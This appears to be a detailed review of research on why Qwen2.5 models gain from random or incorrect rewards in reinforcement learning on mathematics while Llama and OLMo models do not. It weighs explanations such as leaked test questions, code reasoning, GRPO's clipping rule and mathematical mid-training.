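To choose the wrong answers, Shao and colleagues took the untrained model's most common answer to each problem and kept the problems where that answer was wrong. They then rewarded the model for repeating those answers. Many were close to the right ones, so the reward may still have favoured mostly sound working.

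The coin flip is harder to explain, because it rewards right and wrong answers equally often. Biased coins also worked, eventually giving gains of 15 to 20 points, even when the chance of a reward was 1 in 1,000. With that coin, only about one problem per step has a rewarded answer. When the chance was zero, the score didn't change, which follows from GRPO's equations.

The same signals had very different effects on other families. These are the MATH-500 results for the four models that the paper features most prominently:

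| Model | Score before training, % | Signals that clearly raised it | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | All six | 13.8 to 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | All six | 13.2 to 34.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | Correct answers only | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | Informative signals only | 7.2 and 7.4 |

The other nine results for OLMo and Llama ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 11.5. The largest loss must be Llama's, since OLMo started with only 9 points. A single MATH-500 score near 37% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smallest losses could easily be due to chance, but a loss of 11.5 points is much too large to be.

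RLVR with correct rewards raised mathematics scores in all three families, but by very different amounts, so a gain of about 30 points doesn't generalize across them. Random rewards worked nearly as well as correct ones only for some Qwen models. The smaller Qwen models benefited less from random rewards, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to benefit only after more than 100 steps.

The experiment also included base and tuned versions of Llama and OLMo. Models from the same family generally followed similar trends, so the split between families is less likely to come only from comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones. Shao and colleagues suspect that shared pretraining data explains the similarity. They also tried models already trained with reinforcement learning, which barely improved with nearly every reward.

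### How much of the Qwen gain is real?

Part of the apparent difference in how well model families learn may come from how much Shao and colleagues' test understated each family's starting score. They measured untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 41.6%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.6%. Adding the reported gains to 41.6% puts three of the six trained versions between 54.8% and 58.3%, below Hochlehnert and colleagues' score for the untrained model. This comparison is rough because the test set-ups differ.

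Changing the prompt, without any training, can produce a similar gain. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The gain from 300 steps of coin-flip training was only 2 points larger.

The gains reported for Qwen2.5-Math-7B also changed between write-ups, though spurious rewards raised its score substantially in all of them. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the co-authors, gives a gain of 15.8 points for the coin flip reward and 19.8 for the format reward. The June 2025 paper reverses the order, with 21.4 for the coin flip and 13.8 for format. Chandak and colleagues quoted a third figure for format, 16.4, in their audit of baselines.

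Qwen's gains from meaningless rewards also depended on which year's AIME problems were used. On the 2024 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and about 10 from each of the format, incorrect and random rewards. On AIME 2025, correct rewards kept a clear advantage, while the changes from the other rewards ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points. The 2025 problems appeared after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study, so leaked questions could explain the difference between the two years, although the newer test may also have been harder for these models.

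Researchers disagree about why Qwen responds this way. Shao and colleagues now attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which can strengthen behaviors a model already has. *Reasoning or Memorization?* points to leaked test questions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links clipped training on random rewards to changes in how varied the model's outputs are.

### Trying Qwen-tested methods on other families

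Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods that had done well on Qwen. One-shot reinforcement learning, listed in the first table, trains on a single problem. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains on the test questions without their answers and rewards answers that match the current model's majority vote. Both methods consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve Llama or OLMo.

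The methods may still work on other families despite these retests. For TTRL, Shao and colleagues kept the original settings and didn't search widely for better ones, because of the cost. For one-shot training, they used the same problem for every model, although the method's developers had said different models might need different problems. They also left out an entropy bonus, a term that encourages varied outputs, which the developers had found useful.

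Such choices can matter a lot. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500 in the one-shot retest, but the developers' trained version scored 71.2% when Shao and colleagues tested it. That 16-point difference within one model is more than twice the gain that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got from its most helpful signal. A failure on Llama could therefore mean that the method itself depends on something peculiar to Qwen, or only that its settings suit Qwen and not Llama. Either explanation is discouraging for an engineer who plans to copy a recipe without tuning it.

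The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing across model families and including spurious rewards as a control. If a new reward beats the format or random reward by only a few points on Qwen, most of its gain probably doesn't come from the information in the reward. The control is useful even for a group that can afford to train only one model.

### Same mathematics training, different side effects

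Training a model on mathematics may also make it better or worse at other things. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Google's open-weight Gemma-3-12B. They trained both on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 GRPO steps. Each step used 512 problems and 16 answers per problem, or about 1.6 million answers over a whole run, five times as many as a 300-step run in *Spurious Rewards*.

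Both models improved at mathematics, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks, such as coding, knowledge and planning. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions improved Qwen on some knowledge and planning tasks, despite losses elsewhere, but made Gemma worse on every task outside mathematics. The solutions came from Qwen3-32B, so they probably suited the Qwen model better.

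The experiment is confounded because the Qwen model was a base model and the Gemma model was instruction-tuned. A tuned model may have more general skills to lose, so some of the difference could come from the training stage rather than the model family. Even so, a good result on mathematics didn't predict the side effects.

Cheng and colleagues explain how the same training could help one model and hurt another. In their simplified account, a model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours a set of strategies $S$, and in the limiting case the model ends up choosing only from that set, in the same proportions as before. If $M$ is the set of strategies that work on a new task, and $\pi_0$ gives the untrained model's probabilities, the chance of picking a working strategy after training is

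$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}.$$

The same training can help one model and hurt another if they start with different habits. Suppose training leaves a model using only strategies A and B, in their original ratio, but A and C are the ones that work on the new task. A model that starts out using A 30% of the time, B 10%, C 50% and D 10% becomes less likely to pick a working strategy, falling from 80% to 75%, because it stops using C. If another model starts with C at 10% and D at 50% instead, its chance rises from 40% to 75%, because it stops using D.

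The account relies on strong assumptions, including that the training questions don't overlap in the model's internal representation. It also allows for both gains and losses, so the Qwen and Gemma results are consistent with it but don't test it very severely. For more direct evidence, Cheng and colleagues compared the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

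Some of those approaches may not have been new, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. The comparison also covered only Qwen, so it can't show why Gemma moved the other way.

### Coverage can rise or fall

Cheng and colleagues also measured coverage, using pass@1024. Most often, training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics, so the trained models answered more reliably but solved fewer different problems.

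On BoxNet, however, a puzzle that Qwen rarely solved before mathematics training, the training raised its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose, but its pass@1 fell.

Gemma's seemingly contradictory result is possible because pass@1 and pass@1024 are averages over problems. For example, a model might solve one of ten puzzles in 40% of attempts and never solve the other nine, which gives a pass@1 of 4% and a pass@1024 of 10%. If training lowers its success rate on that puzzle to 20% but raises its rate on five others to 0.5% each, its pass@1 falls to about 2% while its pass@1024 rises to about 60%.

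Changing the training data can reverse the result even within one model. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on mathematics and another on the same mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems. Coverage on CodeContests, a programming test, rose for one copy and fell for the other. Testing a second model family is therefore not enough to support a claim that reinforcement learning widens or narrows what a model can solve, because the result also depends on the benchmark and the training mix.

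### A baseline that collapsed on Llama

Changing the model family can also affect whether training stays stable. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents, which look up documents over several turns before answering a question. Its method, SARL, makes the model review its own search after answering and continue searching if something is missing. Part of the reward depends on whether the answer was right before and after the review.

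They developed SARL on Qwen2.5-7B and then compared it with plain GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The scores are average percentages over 500 held-out questions from each of three datasets:

| Training step | Llama, plain GRPO | Llama, SARL | Qwen2.5-7B, SARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 45.7 |
| 200 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 51.3 |
| 300 | 44.4 | 54.3 | 54.1 |

SARL scored almost the same on Qwen and Llama, so its success on Qwen carried over. Plain GRPO got worse on Llama, whereas Search-R1, a comparable search agent without the reviews, generally improved on Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher who saw only the Qwen curves would have had little reason to expect plain training to fail on Llama.

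The comparison also depends on when training stops. At step 100, plain GRPO was about a point ahead of SARL on Llama, which is within sampling error for 1,500 questions. By step 300, GRPO was almost 10 points behind. A trial that stopped at step 100 would have shown no advantage for SARL on Llama.

Training can break down on Qwen as well as Llama. When Lee and colleagues let agents search for up to 32 turns, two other search methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek, broke down on Qwen2.5-7B. AutoRefine ended up making less than one search per question on average. The Llama comparison shows only one training curve per method, so an unlucky run could account for some of the drop.

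Lee and colleagues ran a control similar to the one Shao and colleagues recommend. On Qwen2.5-7B, they replaced the model's reviews with random verdicts of "complete" or "incomplete". The score at the end of training was 41.2%, compared with 55.5% with real reviews. The model still received the normal reward for its final answer, so this differs from coin-flip training. But the result is evidence that Qwen2.5 doesn't improve from every meaningless signal, which makes SARL's improvement on Qwen more credible.

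### An internal pattern that appears in both Qwen and Llama

Some findings about what training does inside a model have held up better. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B in both ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Then they used a sparse crosscoder, a separate network that describes the internal activity of two models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a vector of weights for each model, and comparing the sizes of these vectors gives a score:

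$$\text{NRN} = \frac{\lVert w_{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert w_{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert w_{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}.$$

A score of 0.5 means that a feature matters equally in both models, and a score near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the trained model. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features with scores above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few. The most distinctive features appeared early in supervised fine-tuning and mostly stayed, whereas they kept changing during reinforcement learning.

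Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the same pattern, which is good evidence that it isn't peculiar to Qwen. This is weaker evidence for their conclusion that the pattern applies broadly across architectures, because a pattern present in only half of all model families would appear in both of two randomly chosen families a quarter of the time. However, the behavioural results from Gemma also support their conclusion, since supervised fine-tuning did more widespread damage there than reinforcement learning.

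The study's causal claim has less support outside Qwen. Shi and colleagues identified small sets of features (16 in Qwen2.5-7B) that seemed to control whether reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with other subjects. They tested the features on questions that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong. Switching the features off in the trained Qwen2.5-7B lowered its accuracy on those questions by 20 to 44 points, depending on the test. Strengthening them in the base model raised its accuracy by 12.5 to 56 points.

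The way Shi and colleagues chose the questions meant that the trained model's score could only fall and the base model's could only rise. On a four-option test, random guessing would correct about a quarter of the base model's errors. The larger effects are harder to dismiss, but they come only from Qwen models. So the pattern of change has appeared in two model families, but the evidence that particular features cause the benefit is limited to Qwen.

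### When is one model enough?

Pang and Wang say that testing more model families isn't always informative. They defend using only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in their puzzle experiment by arguing that "the base model is part of the experimental design". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved only 27.1% of the ordinary puzzles after training, so testing it would mostly have shown that it lacked the necessary skills.

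Results from Llama wouldn't strengthen the conclusion that Pang and Wang draw about Qwen from their main comparison. They trained one copy of Qwen on puzzles with several possible solutions, and another on a mixture that included puzzles with only one. Both copies solved about 91% to 92% of the ordinary puzzles. On the hardest test set, the copy trained on the mixture derived its answers step by step 91% of the time, compared with 48% for the other copy. Because the copies started from the same model and reached similar accuracy on ordinary puzzles, the choice of training puzzles is the likely cause of this difference. Pang and Wang also repeated the experiment with other random seeds and a different set of puzzle functions.

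The defence also applies to claims that an effect exists, since these need only one well-controlled case. An experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone would have been enough to establish that scores can rise under random rewards, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from it that rewards hardly matter in general.

The defence only partly holds for claims about mechanisms. Pang and Wang argue that training favours strategies that rule out more wrong answers per token. They tested this by reducing the maximum answer length and by adding constraints to the puzzles, and both changes made Qwen derive more of its answers. This supports their explanation for Qwen, which they chose to make sure the model could carry out the better strategy. Whether the explanation applies to Llama depends on whether Llama can carry it out too.

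Recommending the same training mixture for other models would require evidence from those models, as would estimating how much they would gain. Setting Llama aside as unsuitable is hardest to justify when a study makes claims about how far this training can take a model, because it excludes relevant evidence such as Llama's 27.1%.

Researchers could keep the advantages of a well-chosen model and still test several families by adjusting the task to each one. Pang and Wang object that longer or harder puzzles would introduce arithmetic and memory errors. That is a fair reason not to make the puzzles harder for a strong model like Qwen3-4B, but researchers could still give Llama easier ones, with shorter strings or simpler functions. If Llama reached 90% on those and then stopped deriving answers step by step when the puzzles got harder, the finding would no longer depend on Qwen.

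## Why does Qwen2.5 respond to training differently?

Unlike Llama, Qwen2.5 improves even when the reward carries no information. It also gains more than Llama when the reward is correct. Leaked test questions probably explain part of the improvement from uninformative rewards, but not all of it, because such rewards have also raised scores on problems that no model could have seen. The most useful evidence on the larger gains from correct rewards is that Llama responded much more like Qwen after extra mathematical training.

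### Memorised test questions

Without Qwen2.5's training data, outsiders have to look for leaks indirectly. One way is to show a model the start of a test question and see whether it can write the rest. A team at Fudan University did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, using the first 60% of each question. These are the shares of questions that each model completed word for word, in percent:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
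|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mathematical skill can't explain the word-for-word completions, because most of the truncated questions could continue in many ways. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It produced no word-for-word completions on the two tests that appeared after Qwen2.5's release.

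So Qwen2.5's pretraining data almost certainly included many of the older questions. To test whether that explains the gains from random rewards, the Fudan team wrote a program, RandomCalculation, to generate arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in that data. It builds expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of either 5 or 10 steps and tested it on 300 others.

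The answers often have many decimal places, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost always have been zero. Instead, the team gave partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and a true answer $b$, the reward was

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 1,000, an answer of 999.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 990 earns about 0.5.

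With this reward, Qwen's score rose steadily and passed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought marginal gains at most, which faded as the problems went from 5 steps to 10. When the team inverted the reward to favor wrong answers, performance collapsed. They concluded that Qwen improves under spurious rewards because of leaked questions, not strong mathematical ability.

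The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than it seems, because it changed the training problems as well as the test. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, the same model trained with random rewards on past AIME problems, and its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Hard training problems may therefore be enough to prevent the effect, whether or not the test has leaked. Long decimal arithmetic is also a narrow skill, and a model can be good at competition mathematics without doing such arithmetic reliably.

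### Looking for recall inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B already trained with spurious rewards. They focused on questions that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, and treated those as leaked.

The network's 28 layers process a text in sequence. Yan and colleagues copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and checked whether the right answers came back. Copying activity from the feed-forward blocks, which store much of what a model has memorised, worked better than copying it from the attention blocks, which move information between tokens. They identified layers 18 to 20 as the trigger for recall, and layers 21 and 22 as where the network adapts to the recalled answer. Llama showed no such pattern.

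They then put the original feed-forward weights back into layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Its accuracy on the suspect MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. Restoring those in layers 21 and 22 instead lowered it by 6 points. Accuracy on questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training barely changed.

That contrast is partly a result of the design, because restoring old weights makes the model more like its untrained self, which could already answer the second group of questions. The definition of a leaked question is also doubtful, since a model can go from wrong to right by learning the answer format. The untrained model scored 78% on the suspect MATH-500 questions in this test, even though Yan and colleagues had chosen them as questions it got wrong, so many of its original errors may have come from the test settings. Yan and colleagues also treated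 Minerva Math as contaminated, but Qwen could complete almost none of that benchmark's questions in the Fudan test.

A later experiment in the same study is more convincing. Yan and colleagues built a detector for suspected recall at layer 19 and halved the activity of 50 neurons there whenever it fired. It fired on 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, but on none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. Damping the neurons made 19 of the 128 answers wrong again, so recall does seem to contribute to the gain. The other 109 stayed correct, either because the intervention was too weak to block recall fully or because most of the gain doesn't depend on these neurons.

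Qwen3-8B, a newer model, resembled Qwen2.5-Math-7B in some tests but not in others. It could also complete truncated questions, although spurious training strengthened this ability less than in the older model. One measure of each layer's influence rose to a peak and then fell in both models, but in Qwen3-8B the peak came at layer 33. In individual examples, the answer also built up in a similar way. However, copying activity between the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-8B produced no peak in the middle layers, which looked more like Llama's result.

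Yan and colleagues see the circuit as a general property of how Qwen's architecture responds to spurious training on leaked data. The evidence better supports a claim about Qwen2.5-Math alone. The 1.5B Qwen2.5-Math model showed the same dependence on layers 18 to 20, though on only 38 questions.

### Reasoning in code

Pretraining can leave a model with habits as well as memorised answers. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves a problem by writing a Python program and predicting its output, without being able to run it, which they call code reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of the model's answers to MATH-500 contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others.

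Training with spurious rewards made Qwen2.5 include code in its answers more often. For most reward types, the share of answers with code reached about 90% within 15 steps. With coin-flip rewards, the share rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. Correct rewards also raised the share at first, but it fell again as the model got better at reasoning in words.

More code can explain only part of the improvement. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a rise to 95.6% would have given an overall score of

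$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5\%.$$

That is 10 points above the starting score of 49.4%, while the reported gain from random rewards was about 21 points. Shao and colleagues compared answers to each question before and after training. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the gain came from questions where the model had switched from words to code.

To test whether code causes better answers, they forced each model to begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." No training was involved. The MATH-500 scores, in percent, were:

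| Model | Usual start | Forced to start with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 7.8 |

Code helped the two math models and hurt the other three. Training that rewarded any answer containing the word "python" had similar results. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in more than 99% of its answers, and its score rose at least as much as it had with the Python sentence in the prompt. But the 64.4% it scored with that sentence is almost exactly what Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the untrained model with better test settings, so the sentence may partly have made up for a poor prompt.

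Shao and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving the spurious rewards only to answers without Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward for incorrect answers still worked as well as before on MATH-500, though its benefit shrank on harder tests. Code was therefore essential to the gain from the format reward, but not to the gain from rewarding incorrect answers. Less repetition may also have helped.

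The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B needs a different explanation. It used code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those were right, compared with 61.5% of its answers in words. When trained with correct rewards, majority-vote rewards or rewards for incorrect answers, it improved mostly by giving up code. Random rewards also raised its score, but didn't reduce its use of code. A result about code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B therefore doesn't apply even to the general-purpose model of the same size and generation.

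It's also unclear where Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of using code came from. The model still answered correctly when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar questions, which suggests more than word-for-word recall. But it stopped using code when they rewrote a question as a different story. Shao and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining data included many mathematical solutions written with code.

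### How noise could strengthen a habit

A coin-flip reward raises and lowers the probability of every kind of answer equally often, so its effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping rule prevents them from cancelling completely. The June 2025 version of their paper left the mechanism unresolved, while the February 2026 version presents clipping as the explanation.

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, rewards stop raising a token once its probability ratio $\rho$ passes 1.2, and penalties stop lowering it once $\rho$ falls below 0.8. If rewards are random, the average push on a token is then

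$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.8,\\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2,\\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1.2, \end{cases}$$

where $\nabla\rho$ is the direction that makes the token more likely and $\mu$ is a positive number. Between the limits, upward and downward pushes cancel. Above 1.2 only the downward ones remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones, so clipping tends to return a token to where it started.

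The upper limit in this rule has no effect on tokens whose probability starts above $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. For example, a token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of $1.2 \times 0.85 = 1.02$. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never enters the region where only downward pushes remain. It can still fall below its lower limit of $0.8 \times 0.85 = 0.68$, where only upward pushes remain, so the overall bias for such tokens is upward.

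For a token that starts with a probability of 0.02, the clipping limits are 0.016 and 0.024. A small random rise takes it past the upper limit, and from there training can only push it down. The limits move with each new batch of answers, so a slight advantage for likely tokens can build up over hundreds of steps. Noise would then make the model's common choices even more common. That would help Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose usual approach works well, but not a version of OLMo2-7B that wrote code 98% of the time even though it did better without code.

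The Fudan team used the same reasoning to support their memorisation explanation. In their 10-step arithmetic problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, so its limits were 0.4 and 0.6 and the bias was weak. In leaked questions, the tokens of the right answer were already very likely. This explanation fits their results, but it would apply equally to any answer a model was confident about, memorised or not.

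Shao and colleagues tested the idea by training without clipping. Average token probabilities stayed flat instead of rising, and random rewards brought no reliable improvement over 650 steps. But in two of the three versions of this test, they avoided clipping by changing the batch sizes, which also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight. In the third, they removed the clipping term, and results varied wildly, with some runs still reaching high scores.

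### The case against clipping

*Exploration vs Exploitation*, from December 2025, reports almost the opposite result. In several repeats of the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same main settings, scores often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The clipping rule also never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

They calculated that, under these settings, the ordinary training signal from an answer is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping is too weak to teach the model anything. But the calculation ignores direction. Random pushes largely cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of pushes, while the total from a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. A bias 17 times smaller than the noise would match it after about $17^2 = 289$ pushes. The calculation therefore doesn't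 show that clipping is too weak to matter. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence that clipping isn't necessary.

The two groups agree on part of what clipping does. In the later experiments, the model's outputs became less varied with clipping, as they should if clipping strengthens common choices, and more varied without it. Scores could rise in either case, so a model can improve without concentrating on familiar answers.

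*Exploration vs Exploitation* offers model strength as an alternative. Suppose that a group of $G$ answers contains $n$ correct ones. With accurate rewards, and before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the correct answers together receive a positive score of $n(G-n)/G$. With random rewards, their expected score is zero. The difference is what the researchers call the damage:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

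In a group of 16 answers, the damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Stronger models get more answers right, so random rewards should harm them less and their training curves should be steadier.

But the formula gives the same damage for 2 correct answers as for 14, so it doesn't by itself separate strong models from weak ones. The researchers add that mistakes in strong models' rewards are less often the harmful kind, where a wrong answer is rewarded. This argument explains why noise does less harm to a strong model, but not where an improvement would come from.

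Their evidence from outside Qwen is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of DeepSeek's distilled models. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps with random rewards and no clipping, before training became unstable. It also improved with clipping, so the Llama architecture doesn't prevent such gains. But DeepSeek had reported 89.1% for the same model with a much longer answer limit, so training may have helped it finish within the shorter limit without making it better at mathematics.

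### Fit between model and task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that a model's family matters less than how well its existing abilities suit the task. They call this model-task alignment and measure it by pass@k before training. If they are right, poor rewards should help Llama as well as Qwen, but only on tasks that suit the model being trained.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several kinds of reward, on mathematics or on logic puzzles. The tests included Operation and Counterfactual, two parts of a reasoning benchmark called KOR-Bench that is designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Both models had high pass@k on these, and on Operation neither could complete a single truncated question word for word. SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was a poor fit for both. The scores, in percent, were:

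| Test | Model | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| MATH-500 | Llama | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Operation | Qwen | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Operation | Llama | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Counterfactual | Qwen | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 |
| Counterfactual | Llama | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 |
| SynLogic | Qwen | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 |
| SynLogic | Llama | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

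The Operation results are hard to explain by leaked questions alone. Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score and raised Llama's by 8.8 points. But rewarding correct formatting raised Llama's score by almost as much, 8.4 points, so Llama may mainly have learned how to present its answers. Llama had little room to improve on Counterfactual.

Correct rewards helped in every case in the table, including on SynLogic, where both models started near zero. This is encouraging for standard RLVR. When a model fits a task poorly, shortcuts such as random rewards seem to stop working before training with correct rewards does.

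Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from different experiments in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained small Qwen and Llama models on as few as eight problems, with partly wrong answer keys, or with rewards based on the model's own outputs. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept improving even when up to 70% of the reference answers were wrong. Llama models did worse once half were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. The weakness therefore isn't specific to Llama.

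The training curves differed too. When trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to come within 1% of its highest training reward, and by then it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Rahman and colleagues concluded that Llama was memorising the training answers. Its correct answers followed from their stated reasoning much less often than Qwen's, as judged by another language model. Lack of variety wasn't the problem, since Llama's outputs were more varied than Qwen's.

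### Giving Llama a different start

Qwen and Llama differ in too many ways for a comparison of the finished models to show which part of pretraining matters, so Rahman and colleagues changed Llama-3.2-3B before reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of the base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another as it was. They then fine-tuned versions of each on answers to the same 43,500 problems, either with full working or with only the final solution.

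Fine-tuning on full working made the biggest difference. It slowed the rise in training reward, improved the link between reasoning and answers, and led to larger gains on new problems. The extra mathematical text strengthened the effect. Llama with both kinds of preparation did best when trained on eight problems, with majority-vote rewards, and with 70% of the answer key wrong. Extra text followed by fine-tuning on solutions alone brought modest gains only with the faulty answer key. Meta's own instruction-tuned version hardly improved.

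This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of model families, because every version started from the same Llama model. It also shows that Llama's architecture wasn't the obstacle. However, the full working contained about four times as many tokens as the solutions alone. That difference is tiny next to the 52 billion tokens of extra text, but it could have affected the copy that didn't receive that text.

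*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had already applied the same idea on a larger scale to make Llama respond to ordinary RLVR. It mid-trained Llama base models on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion tokens at a falling learning rate, in separate branches that emphasised different styles of written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then worked much better and largely closed the gap with Qwen2.5 models of similar size.

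One high-quality collection of mathematical web pages improved the later gains, but another popular collection did not. Long worked solutions also helped, though they could make answers too wordy and training unstable. A small gain on Llama may therefore reflect what Llama learned before the experiment as much as the method being tested.

The two studies show that mathematical mid-training and worked solutions can produce a Qwen-like response to training, which makes them a plausible cause of Qwen2.5's behavior. Neither study shows that Alibaba used either in training Qwen2.5.

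### What open training data can show

The Allen Institute publishes many intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so researchers can test when the response appears. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in pretraining and mid-training and trained them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. For versions from early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. For the version from the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3 points.

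After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards brought an average gain of 26.8 points. The problems were new, so leaked questions can't explain this gain, but four of the eight runs produced most of it. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. Mid-training seems to allow large gains from random rewards, but not reliably.

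Mao and colleagues then tested whether better sampled answers explain the difference, as the argument about model strength implies. They trained the version from the end of pretraining and the one from early mid-training on the same saved answers, with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the answers came from the later version, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. Both the quality of the answers and the model being trained therefore affected the improvement.

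In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. A mid-training version that started at 20.5% on real problems reached as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. Since there was no question to solve, the training may have strengthened a general way of answering. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this could be as superficial as sampling answers more reliably.

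Researchers can take such tests further with Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of 7B models that the Allen Institute trained with RLVR directly from the Olmo 3 base model. The data from pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning are all public. Besides searching the data for test questions, researchers can count how often its solutions use code or long written working, and compare that with how often the model's own answers do. With enough computing power, they could repeat mid-training without one type of data and see whether the response to reinforcement learning changes.

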